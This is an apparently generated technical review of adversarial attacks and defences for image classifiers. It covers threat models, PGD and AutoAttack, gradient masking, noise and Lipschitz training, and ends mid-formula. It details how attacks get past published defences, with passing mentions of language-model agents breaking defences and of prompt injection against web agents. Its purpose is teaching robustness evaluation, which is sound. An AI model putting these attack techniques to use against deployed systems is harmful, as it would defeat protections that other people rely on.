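# Training for robustness to unseen attacks with random perturbations and Lipschitz regularisation

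## Attacks, threat models and what counts as unseen

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an attacker changes a photograph's pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now mislabels it. The usual defence, adversarial training, generates such inputs during training and teaches the model to classify them correctly. It works best against the kind of attack used in training. Other defences train without attacks. They add random noise to the training inputs, keep a network's internal activations steady under small random changes, or limit how fast the output can change with the input, which is measured by the Lipschitz constant. Part of their appeal is that a defence designed without a particular attack in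 mind might also withstand attacks its designer never thought of.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples". In experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest alteration that would change each image's label. Alterations of about 0.06 per pixel (root mean square) reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random Gaussian noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, yet 51% of them were still labelled correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" close to ordinary images, which random sampling rarely hits. Some of the altered digits also fooled a network trained on entirely different images, so the effect is not specific to one training run.

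### One image and the changes around it

Most research on these defences uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the model receives it as a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An attack adds a second list of 3,072 numbers, the perturbation δ.

Researchers measure the size of δ with a norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of its 3,072 squared entries. The budget ε is the largest change allowed in the chosen norm. For CIFAR-10 the customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets every colour value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Locally Stable Deep Neural Networks*, put this at about 13% of the standard deviation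 of a colour channel. The allowed images fill a tiny 3,072-dimensional box around the original.

The norm and budget are part of the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) argues that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false. An attacker with no limits could, for example, replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. Other attackers can only submit inputs and see the probability of each class or just the predicted label. Some have no access to the model and must work from something like the training data. The paper recommends white-box tests, following the principle from cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret. The attacker in these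 tests therefore knows the defence, but the defender may not know which attack to expect.

Clean accuracy is the share of test images a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack. A stable model gives the same output throughout the neighbourhood of an input, but that output can be wrong, so robustness in this sense requires both stability and correctness.

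### Adversarial training and its price

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's parameters, L the loss (how badly the model does on that image), S the set of perturbations that the threat model allows, and E an average over the data. The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the δ in S that maximises the loss. The outer problem is training, which searches for parameters that make the average of this maximum loss small.

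Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the trainer approximates the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss depends on each pixel value, moves every value a small fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, pulls any value that has left the box back to its edge, and repeats.

This repetition slows training. An ordinary training update takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each step of the inner search adds another pair. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, used a single step and expected training to take twice as long. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2/255 on CIFAR-10, which makes eight pairs of passes per update. That fits the five- to tenfold overhead that Jin and Rinard cite for standard PGD training.

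Adversarial training also reduces accuracy on clean images. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% on clean images after ordinary training. After adversarial training it reached 87.3%, and 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255. Results have improved somewhat since. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists robust CIFAR-10 models with 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, at the same ε. None of them beats an ordinary model of matching architecture on clean images.

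The result also comes without a guarantee. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that an approximate search for the worst perturbation often finds a milder one, so training minimises only a lower bound on the true worst-case loss.

### What a Lipschitz constant limits

A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. This bound holds for all pairs of inputs if the constant is global, but only for inputs near a given one if it is local.

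A linear function shows why this matters. Suppose a model separates cats from dogs with a single score, s(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b, and answers "cat" when the score is positive. A perturbation δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + … + w₃₀₇₂δ₃₀₇₂. If no entry of δ exceeds ε in size, then

|s(x + δ) − s(x)| ≤ ε (|w₁| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|)

The sum in brackets is the Lipschitz constant of the score for the ℓ∞ norm. An attacker reaches the limit exactly by adding ε to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every one with a negative weight, or by doing the reverse to lower the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this calculation to argue that many tiny changes can add up to one large change in the output.

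If the 3,072 weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, no attack can move the score by more than about 0.96. An image with a score of 2 is therefore safe, but one with a score of 0.5 is not. Lipschitz limits appeal to people worried about unseen attacks because the inequality holds for every δ in the box, whether the attacker found it by following gradients, by trial and error or by a method not yet invented.

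Robustness depends on the margin (how far the score lies from the decision boundary) relative to the Lipschitz constant, so a small constant is not enough by itself. Dividing all the weights by ten, for example, reduces both the constant and the scores to a tenth but leaves exactly the same images vulnerable. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) notes that a constant function, the extreme case, has L = 0 and is useless.

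The constant also depends on the norm. For the ℓ2 norm, it is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If every weight has size 0.01, this length is about 0.55, and a perturbation with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 can change the score by at most 0.28.

A deep network is not linear, so its slope varies from place to place, and a global limit on that slope can be far too pessimistic. Szegedy and colleagues computed an upper bound on the slope of each of eight layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the product of these bounds is roughly 790,000. They stress that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, although a small one rules them out. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (2017) also favours local constants, because an ideal classifier is nearly flat within each class and changes sharply between classes. The global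 constant reflects only the sharp zones, where few images lie.

### Four things a defender may not know

"Unseen attack" can mean several things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

The defender may not know the attack method. Mądry and colleagues also trained networks against the fast gradient sign method, which takes one large step where PGD takes several small ones. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 such a network scores 90.3% on clean images and 0.0% under PGD, in the comparison that Jin and Rinard print. Norm, budget and allowed box were all the same. Only the search was new. (A defence can also stop gradient-following searches merely by making the gradients uninformative, which researchers call gradient masking, while the adversarial examples stay where they were.)

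An attack may exceed the expected budget, as when a model trained at 8/255 faces perturbations of 12/255. Robust accuracy at 8/255 does not establish robust accuracy at 12/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) therefore criticises testing at one fixed ε and measures 30 defences across a range of perturbation sizes. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) judges the gains from existing approaches on this problem to be limited.

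Threat models also differ in their norm. On the CIFAR-10 image, an attack that moves every value by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of √3072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is more than three times the common ℓ2 limit of 0.5. But an attack within that ℓ2 limit can move a single colour value by 127 steps, far more than the 8 steps the ℓ∞ limit allows. Neither set of perturbations contains the other, so robustness to one does not imply robustness to the other.

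Finally, the attacker may make a different kind of change, such as rotating the picture, shifting its colours, covering part of it with a patch or, where the input is text, rewriting a sentence. Norms on pixel values describe such changes badly. Shifting a photograph one pixel sideways can change a value beside a black-and-white edge by 255 steps, about 32 times the budget, though a viewer sees the same picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites work in which shifts of hue and saturation reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes.

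Real attackers have little reason to keep their changes within a norm bound. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video or film it off a television screen, and viewers will notice the changes but not mind them. This attacker must preserve the content, and Gilmer and colleagues set out a scale of such limits, from changes that nobody can detect to inputs with no restriction.

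Researchers have used the word "unforeseen" loosely. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) uses it for any attack that is unknown to the defence's designer and leaves the true label unchanged, and builds tests from adversarial fog, snow and JPEG compression. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) proposes a stricter definition. It treats a threat model as a rule that assigns each input a set of allowed alterations, and calls an adversary unforeseen only if its set strictly contains the set used in training. Under this definition, a larger budget counts as unforeseen, but a new search method within the same set does not. Simply replacing the ℓ∞ box with the ℓ2 ball does not count either, because neither contains the other. The definition leaves out cases that matter in practice, so it is safer to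 state each time which of method, budget, norm or kind of change was new.

### How much attack-free methods still assume

A method that trains without attacks can still make assumptions about them, as Jin and Rinard's does. For each training image, it picks without any search a random corner of the ℓ∞ box around the image, where every colour value is moved up or down by exactly ε, and the opposite corner. It then penalises the network for responding differently to the two. The designer still chooses the budget (8/255 by the end of training), the shape of the box and the kind of change (to pixel values), so only the attack method is left unspecified.

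Other methods in this family also build in assumptions about the attack. In randomised smoothing, where the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies of the input, the type of noise is matched to a norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) pairs Gaussian noise with ℓ2 guarantees and Laplacian noise with ℓ1. The Lipschitz-based guarantees in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) also apply to a chosen norm and ε. Penalties on the network's slope at each training image assume less about the attack budget, because they need no radius, but the designer still chooses a norm and a strength for the penalty. Robustness achieved with no description of the attack anywhere in training is rarer than the label "attack-free" suggests.

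### Two hopes and a doubt

The first hoped-for benefit is faster training. Jin and Rinard evaluate the network at two extra points per image, which takes an amount of computation they compare to three parallel forward passes. They report 3 hours of training on one GPU, against 80 hours for standard PGD training. The 80-hour figure comes from other researchers' work, so the comparison is rough. Faster variants of adversarial training have since narrowed the gap.

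The second hope is wider coverage of attacks. Adversarial training fits the model to the perturbations its search finds, and *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2019) states that the resulting robustness does not extend to larger perturbations or unseen attacks. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) observes that even training against several threat models leaves out other imperceptible changes. A model that is smooth around its inputs might do better, because smoothness is not tied to one search. Jin and Rinard therefore tested a single model under ℓ2, ℓ∞ and Wasserstein attacks. The Wasserstein distance measures a change by how far it moves brightness across the image.

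Average robustness over random directions may be a poor guide to robustness in the worst direction. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the general problem with a system that fails once in a billion cases, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the problem also applies to training. Random noise with zero mean has, on average, no component along any given weight vector, so most noisy images are no harder than clean ones. In their MNIST experiment with ε = 0.25, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples. After training with random noise of the same maximum size, the error was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. After adversarial training, it was 17.9%.

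Those noise-trained networks only had to label noisy images correctly, whereas the newer methods penalise the change in output that the noise causes. This helps for a linear score. The average squared response to random ±ε changes is ε² times the squared length of the weight vector, so reducing it also lowers the upper bound on the worst-case response, although the gap between the average and the worst case can grow with the number of pixels. A deep network's output can vary nonlinearly between the sampled points, so a small response at a few random corners does not limit the response in unsampled directions. Jin and Rinard concede that their penalty makes a network smooth on average, while stability is a property of the worst case.

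## How robustness is tested and why it is often overestimated

Testers cannot try every image in a 3,072-dimensional box, so they run an attack and count the images on which it fails. The resulting robust accuracy is an upper limit, because the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of those images. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that one successful attack is enough to refute a defence, whereas its designer would have to show that no attack can succeed.

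### Projected gradient descent, step by step

PGD starts at a random point in the box around the image and then repeats one update:

x_{k+1} = Proj( x_k + α · sign(∇L(x_k, y)) )

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss, α is the step size, and Proj is the projection back into the box and the range of valid pixel values. PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, because under the ℓ∞ norm, changing every value by α makes a perturbation no larger than changing one value by α.

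With a budget of 8, a colour value of 100 on the 0–255 scale can range from 92 to 108. If the random start is 97 and the loss keeps rising with this value, PGD with a step of 2 moves it to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107. The next step would reach 109, which the projection reduces to 108. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, and any of them may reverse direction because PGD computes a new gradient at every step.

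A PGD run can end at a local peak of the loss where the model still classifies the image correctly. Testers therefore restart PGD from new random points and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

The tester has several choices to make, and poor ones make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blame the fixed step size and the usual loss function. With a fixed step size, the loss tends to level off after a few iterations, so using many steps does not make an attack strong.

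### AutoAttack and its gradient-free component

Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with settings fixed in advance. Two of them are versions of Auto-PGD, which starts with a step as wide as the box. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if too few recent steps have raised the loss and resumes from the best point so far.

The first version uses cross-entropy, the ordinary training loss. The second uses a loss built from the scores z that the network gives each class before it converts them to probabilities:

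(z_rival − z_correct) / (z_1st − z_3rd)

Croce and Hein's loss takes the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves this ratio unchanged. Under cross-entropy, the same multiplication pushes the top probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published network where this happened for almost every pixel value. Dividing its scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, made PGD work. Across 43 networks, Auto-PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with the new loss. The best standard PGD with cross-entropy left 54.8%, so changing the loss mattered more than changing the step rule.

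The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes random changes to the image, reads the class scores and keeps the changes that help the attack, for up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

The table gives Croce and Hein's results for five CIFAR-10 defences at a budget of about 8/255. Feature scattering generates its training perturbations without labels. CURE penalises the curvature of the loss, and JARN trains a network so that its input gradients resemble natural images. k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) sets all but the largest outputs of each layer to zero.

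| Defence | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported robust accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.1 | 47.0 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 |
| Feature scattering | 90.0 | 60.6 | 64.4 | 37.3 | 38.5 | 59.1 | 36.6 |
| CURE | 83.1 | 41.4 | 41.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 | 47.7 | 38.5 |
| JARN | 93.8 | 15.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 58.1 | 71.4 | 0.3 |
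| k-WTA | 79.3 | 52.4 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 |

Square Attack, which does not use gradients, is usually weaker than the gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10, but it is worth including because it can work better on networks such as k-WTA. Small input changes switch different units of that network on and off, so its output jumps and its gradients are of little use. Square Attack did better on k-WTA than either version of Auto-PGD, and FAB found no adversarial examples. Square Attack cannot replace the gradient-based attacks, though, because it mostly failed on JARN, where they succeeded.

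Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components. For all but one model, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence.

### How PGD can miss a nearby adversarial example

Suppose the input is a single number, x = 0.50, with a budget of 0.10, and the model is right whenever its score is positive. The score follows straight lines between these points:

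| x | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 3.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | −1.4 |

The score crosses zero at 0.572, so every x from there to 0.60 is an adversarial example within the budget.

Suppose PGD starts at 0.50 with a step of 0.02. The score falls to the right, so the attack moves to 0.52. There the score rises to the right, so the attack moves back to 0.50. It alternates between these two points however many steps the tester allows, and the tester records the input as robust. This is gradient masking, because the small dip at 0.51 stops PGD from reaching the adversarial examples without removing any of them.

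A search that ignores gradients and tries both ends of the range finds the error. Random restarts also work here, because 35% of the starting points lie beyond 0.53. They help much less in high dimensions. If a start had to fall in the right 35% of the range for each of ten pixel values, about one start in 36,000 would succeed.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports a similar shape in real networks. Along the gradient direction, the loss of a masked network rises sharply close to the image and then quickly drops, whereas the loss of an undefended network rises and stays high.

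The design of a defence can also cause masking. Athalye and colleagues describe defences with steps that have no usable derivative, defences that add randomness at test time, and defences whose computation is so long that gradients vanish or explode. To attack the first kind, they run the defence unchanged but replace the non-differentiable step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the second, they average the gradient over many random draws.

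### Why defences trained by regularisation are exposed

Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst points its search can find. A regulariser usually measures something easier to compute, such as the slope of the loss at a training image or the change in output at a few random neighbours. Training can improve that measurement without moving the decision boundary.

A simple two-class model shows how a penalty on the slope of the loss can almost vanish without any gain in robustness. Its score is 2 − 25(x − 0.50), so the boundary lies at 0.58, again within the budget of 0.10. With the usual loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the slope of the loss at x = 0.50 is about 3. If training multiplies the score by ten, the model becomes extremely confident and that slope shrinks to about 0.0000005, but the boundary is still at 0.58 and every answer is the same. A penalty on the slope of the score would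 discourage this scaling, since that slope grows from 25 to 250. But the penalty applies only where the trainer measures the slope, and the score can be flat at the training images and steep a short distance away.

Training can also make the loss surface jagged, as in the example with the dip. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found this even in some runs of TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked images. These runs also had inflated accuracy under ten-step PGD.

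The direction in which training flattens the surface also matters. *Likelihood Landscapes* (2020) found that regularisers were better than adversarial training at flattening it in random directions, but the regularised networks were less robust than the adversarially trained ones, which were flattened in the directions that attacks use.

Some regularised defences keep most of their reported robustness under stronger attacks. CURE lost only about 3 points under AutoAttack. A defence that penalises departures of the loss from a straight line kept its reported 52.8%, although its training does search for the point where the departure is largest. JARN fell to 0.3%. Stronger gradient attacks caused the fall, so gradient masking does not explain it; the original attack was too weak. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (2019), which introduced JARN, had shown a loss surface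 less steep than that of an ordinary network, but this was poor evidence of robustness.

### What later attacks did to published defences

Athalye and colleagues examined the nine defences at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. They attacked each defence within its own threat model. Seven relied on uninformative gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely, reducing four to 0% accuracy, and broke the seventh partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the two defences that did not rely on such gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

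Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence under test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from three major conferences, nearly all of which had already faced adaptive attacks, and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen using well-known techniques. Designers commonly made the mistake of reusing an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The results show that designers' own adaptive tests often fall short, but they don't give a failure rate for the field, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences to illustrate different ideas.

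Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by collecting 51 implementations of defences and having language-model agents attack them. The best agent succeeded on 21% of them in March 2025, and agents have improved greatly since. The paper also reports that later analysis showed more than thirty published defences to be ineffective.

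The pattern has continued, with some exceptions. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found that the defence's loss surface was full of spikes, and judged that two existing tests would have exposed the gradient masking. *Keep It Real* (2025) re-examined defences that compress and reconstruct an image to remove the perturbation. One looked robust to attacks that used its own gradients, but failed against black-box attacks and attacks that used approximated gradients. Two others, which produce more realistic reconstructions, lost little accuracy under adaptive attack. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites adaptive attacks that also got past twelve defences for language models.

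### Checks to ask for

The most important test is an adaptive attack on the complete defence, preferably run by people who want the defence to fail. AutoAttack is not a substitute, because it uses the same settings for every defence.

The next tests should be gradient-free attacks and adversarial examples made on another model. If either beats a white-box gradient attack, the gradients are probably misleading, since a white-box attacker has strictly more information. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) gives a reasonable example of such testing. Its defence sets some internal values to zero, which could block gradients, so the evaluation included AutoAttack and adversarial examples made on the unmodified models.

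More steps and restarts should make little difference once an attack has converged. In *MemLoss* (2025), raising PGD from 40 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy only from 52.23% to 52.10%. This shows that more PGD steps have little effect, but a different attack could still lower accuracy further. A model in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) scored 51.31% under 50-step PGD but only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

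Accuracy should fall to zero as ε grows. At 255/255 the attack can produce any possible image, including those the model assigns to other classes, so any remaining accuracy means the attack failed to find them. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which studied classifiers that read marks on ballots, found that one network still had 16% accuracy at this ε, and traced this to gradient masking.

Finally, the attack used for the main reported result should not be used for tuning. If a designer trains with random noise but chooses its strength by accuracy under PGD at 8/255, that choice depends on the attack's method, norm and budget. The defence may still be good, but the attack is no longer unseen. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) notes that even a careful average gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack.

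### The result to beat

Brau and colleagues name a network by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10, with about 74% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also reports that it ranks first on RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used adversarial training on 300 million generated images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They project a ceiling near 90% for this approach, which would take around 10³⁰ operations to reach.

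Two other results are slightly higher. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% under AutoAttack with 95.76% clean accuracy, also from adversarial training. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised a leading model from 73.71% to 75.28% without retraining it, by replacing internal values close to their average with the average. This second result needs more caution because the replacement blocks gradients near the average, and Amini and colleagues chose its range to maximise measured robustness. A fair benchmark is therefore 74–75%, but only for the ℓ∞ norm at 8/255.

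Much of that score comes from the extra data. A smaller model by Wu and colleagues reached 56.85% under 40-step PGD when trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, and 73.77% when nine-tenths of its training images were generated. A noise or Lipschitz method that uses only the original images should therefore be compared with adversarial training on the same data, which scores closer to 55% than to 75%.

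## Training on random noise

Adversarial training uses most of its computation to search for the worst perturbation of each image. Training on random perturbations skips this search. Generating the noise takes almost no computation and involves no attack, although the designer still chooses its type and size.

### Three training objectives

Noise augmentation adds fresh noise δ to each training image and asks the network for the original label:

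min over θ of E [ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Training on random noise replaces the maximum over δ in Mądry and colleagues' formula with an average. The noise can be uniform, which changes each colour value by an independent random amount between −ε and ε, or Gaussian, which has a typical size σ but no hard limit.

Stability training uses the label only for the clean image and asks the noisy copy to produce the same output, whatever that output is. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, minimise

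L(θ, x, y) + α · D( f(x), f(x + δ) )

where f is the network's output, D measures the distance between two outputs, and α sets the strength of the penalty. They separated the two terms because plain noise augmentation made their network underfit. On a task of ranking similar images, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1 and 5,065 with σ = 0.2, on pixel values between 0 and 1. Stability training raised it slightly, to 7,368.

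For classification, D is the cross-entropy between the class probabilities for the clean image and those for the noisy copy. Minimising it pushes the two predictions to be confident as well as to agree. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, stability training left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged (77.9% against 77.8%) and raised accuracy on heavily compressed copies from 61.1% to 67.9%. Zheng and colleagues tested compression, resizing and cropping but no adversarial attacks, so these results provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker.

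Both objectives treat all noisy copies alike, although an attacker cares only about the worst one. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore train on the tail of the losses. For each image, the trainer draws many perturbations and averages the loss over the worst share ρ of them. This average is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which has a convenient formula:

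CVaR₁₋ρ = min over t of { t + E [ max( L(θ, x + δ, y) − t, 0 ) ] / ρ }

The best t is the loss that only a share ρ of the perturbations exceeds. With ρ = 1, the objective is ordinary noise augmentation, and as ρ shrinks towards 0, it approaches the worst-case loss. In Robey and colleagues' experiments, a smaller ρ improved accuracy under attack but reduced clean accuracy.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2025) describes the goal as robustness to most perturbations instead of all of them. In the high-dimensional settings that Robey analyses, a classifier can reach this weaker goal while remaining as accurate on clean data as the best possible classifier, which is not true of worst-case robustness.

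### What small noise penalises

Adding small random noise to the training inputs acts as a penalty on the network's slope. Bishop (1995) derived this with a Taylor expansion in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*.

Take a network with one output f(x) and a target t. Let the noise ξ have independent entries with mean zero and variance η². Then

f(x + ξ) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂f/∂xᵢ + ½ Σᵢⱼ ξᵢ ξⱼ ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

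Substitute this into the squared error ½(f(x + ξ) − t)² and average over the noise. Terms with a single ξᵢ average to zero. Products ξᵢξⱼ also average to zero, except that ξᵢ² averages to η². What remains, up to order η², is

½(f − t)² + (η²/2) [ ‖∇f‖² + (f − t) Σᵢ ∂²f/∂xᵢ² ]

The noise has added two terms to the ordinary error. One is the squared Euclidean length of the gradient, which is never negative. The other involves curvature and can take either sign. (Bishop's printed version has an extra factor of one half on the curvature term, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

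Bishop argues that the curvature term becomes negligible by the end of training. A flexible network with plenty of data learns the average target for each input, up to an error of order η². Individual differences f − t can still be large, but their average for each input is of order η², which makes the curvature term of order η⁴. Training with noise therefore has the same solution, to order η², as training without noise with (η²/2)‖∇f‖² added to the loss.

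Real training sets are finite, and a network need not learn the average target. Yuan, Li and Kuruoğlu (2023), in *Robustness Enhancement in Neural Networks with Alpha-Stable Training Noise*, cite An's (1996) objection that noise also adds a term that depends on the fitting errors, so the equivalence is not exact. The noise must also be small. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 per colour value looks small, but its Euclidean length on a CIFAR-10 image is about 1.0, twice the common ℓ2 budget, and the expansion has to hold over that whole distance. The expansion fails for the heavy-tailed noise that Yuan and colleagues studied, because that noise has infinite variance. They found that training on it often prepared networks for other kinds of random noise better than training on Gaussian noise did, but they did not study adversarial perturbations.

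Penalising the change in output gives a more direct route to the gradient. For symmetric noise, the same expansion gives

E [ (f(x + ξ) − f(x))² ] = η² ‖∇f(x)‖² + terms of order η⁴

Dividing the mean squared output difference by η² therefore estimates the squared gradient norm without computing the gradient with respect to the image. For a network with several outputs, it estimates the sum of their squared gradient norms. An estimate from one random draw has a standard deviation about 1.4 times the true value, and averaging 200 draws reduces this to 10% of the true value. Training can tolerate rough estimates because it averages over many images and updates.

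Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, and there the penalty has a loophole. Suppose a two-class network has score s and assigns probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) to one class. If the score is linear near the image, small noise adds

(η²/2) · p(1 − p) · ‖∇s‖²

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Training can therefore bring this term close to zero by scaling up the scores, without moving the decision boundary. The same is true of a penalty on the slope of the loss.

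Random noise of the usual size almost never pushes an image across the decision boundary. If it did, it would close the loophole, because confident mistakes incur a high loss.

### Noise and the number of inputs

Return to the linear score with 3,072 weights of 0.01, which the worst perturbation within a budget of 8/255 moves by about 0.96. Random noise moves each value by +ε or −ε with equal chance. Most of the effects cancel, and the typical (root mean square) change grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

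√3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017

The ratio is √3,072, or about 55. An attacker can easily change the label of an image with a score of 0.5, but random noise would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations to do so. For random noise to typically move the score as far as the attack does, it would need an amplitude of about 443 steps per colour value, and the full range in an ordinary image file is only 255.

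For the ℓ∞ norm, the ratio is the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. It is largest when the weights are equal and falls to 1 if a single pixel value determines the score. For an ℓ2 budget, the ratio is √3,072 whatever the weights are, because the worst perturbation points along the weight vector and a random one is almost perpendicular to it.

Training on the tail of the noise barely helps here. The random changes in the score follow a bell curve, so the worst 5% average about 2 standard deviations from the mean. Even the largest of a million draws would be only about 5 standard deviations from the mean, while the attack's change is 55. In theory, CVaR training on random samples approaches the worst case as ρ goes to 0, but no practical number of samples gets near it.

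The same square root appears in deep networks, even though they are not linear. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) had separated robustness to noise from robustness to attacks in theory, for linear classifiers among others. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the analysis to any classifier whose decision boundary is flat enough. If the nearest point on the boundary lies at Euclidean distance r, a perturbation in a random direction needs a length of around √d × r to change the label, where d is the number of inputs. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applied the analysis to other types of noise.

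The 2016 paper also covers an attacker who searches for the best combination of m randomly chosen directions. The required length falls to about √(d/m) × r, where d is the number of input dimensions and r is the length of the optimal perturbation. Even a limited search therefore removes much of the protection that random directions offer. When m is only 1% of d, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long as the optimal one, which can still be hard to see.

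Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks by comparing measured perturbation lengths with predicted ones. With m between a quarter and a hundredth of d, the average ratio of measured to predicted length was between 1.00 and 1.10. This is good evidence for the square-root rule in those networks, but the measurements did not include the case of a single random direction, where the theory requires the flattest boundaries.

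### Classifiers that noise cannot expose

A classifier can be accurate, withstand random noise and still be vulnerable on nearly every input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved that all of this can hold at once. Their simplest theorem concerns one image at distance r from a flat boundary. If noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius R around the image, the chance that it changes the label is at most

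½ (1 − r²/R²)^(d/2)

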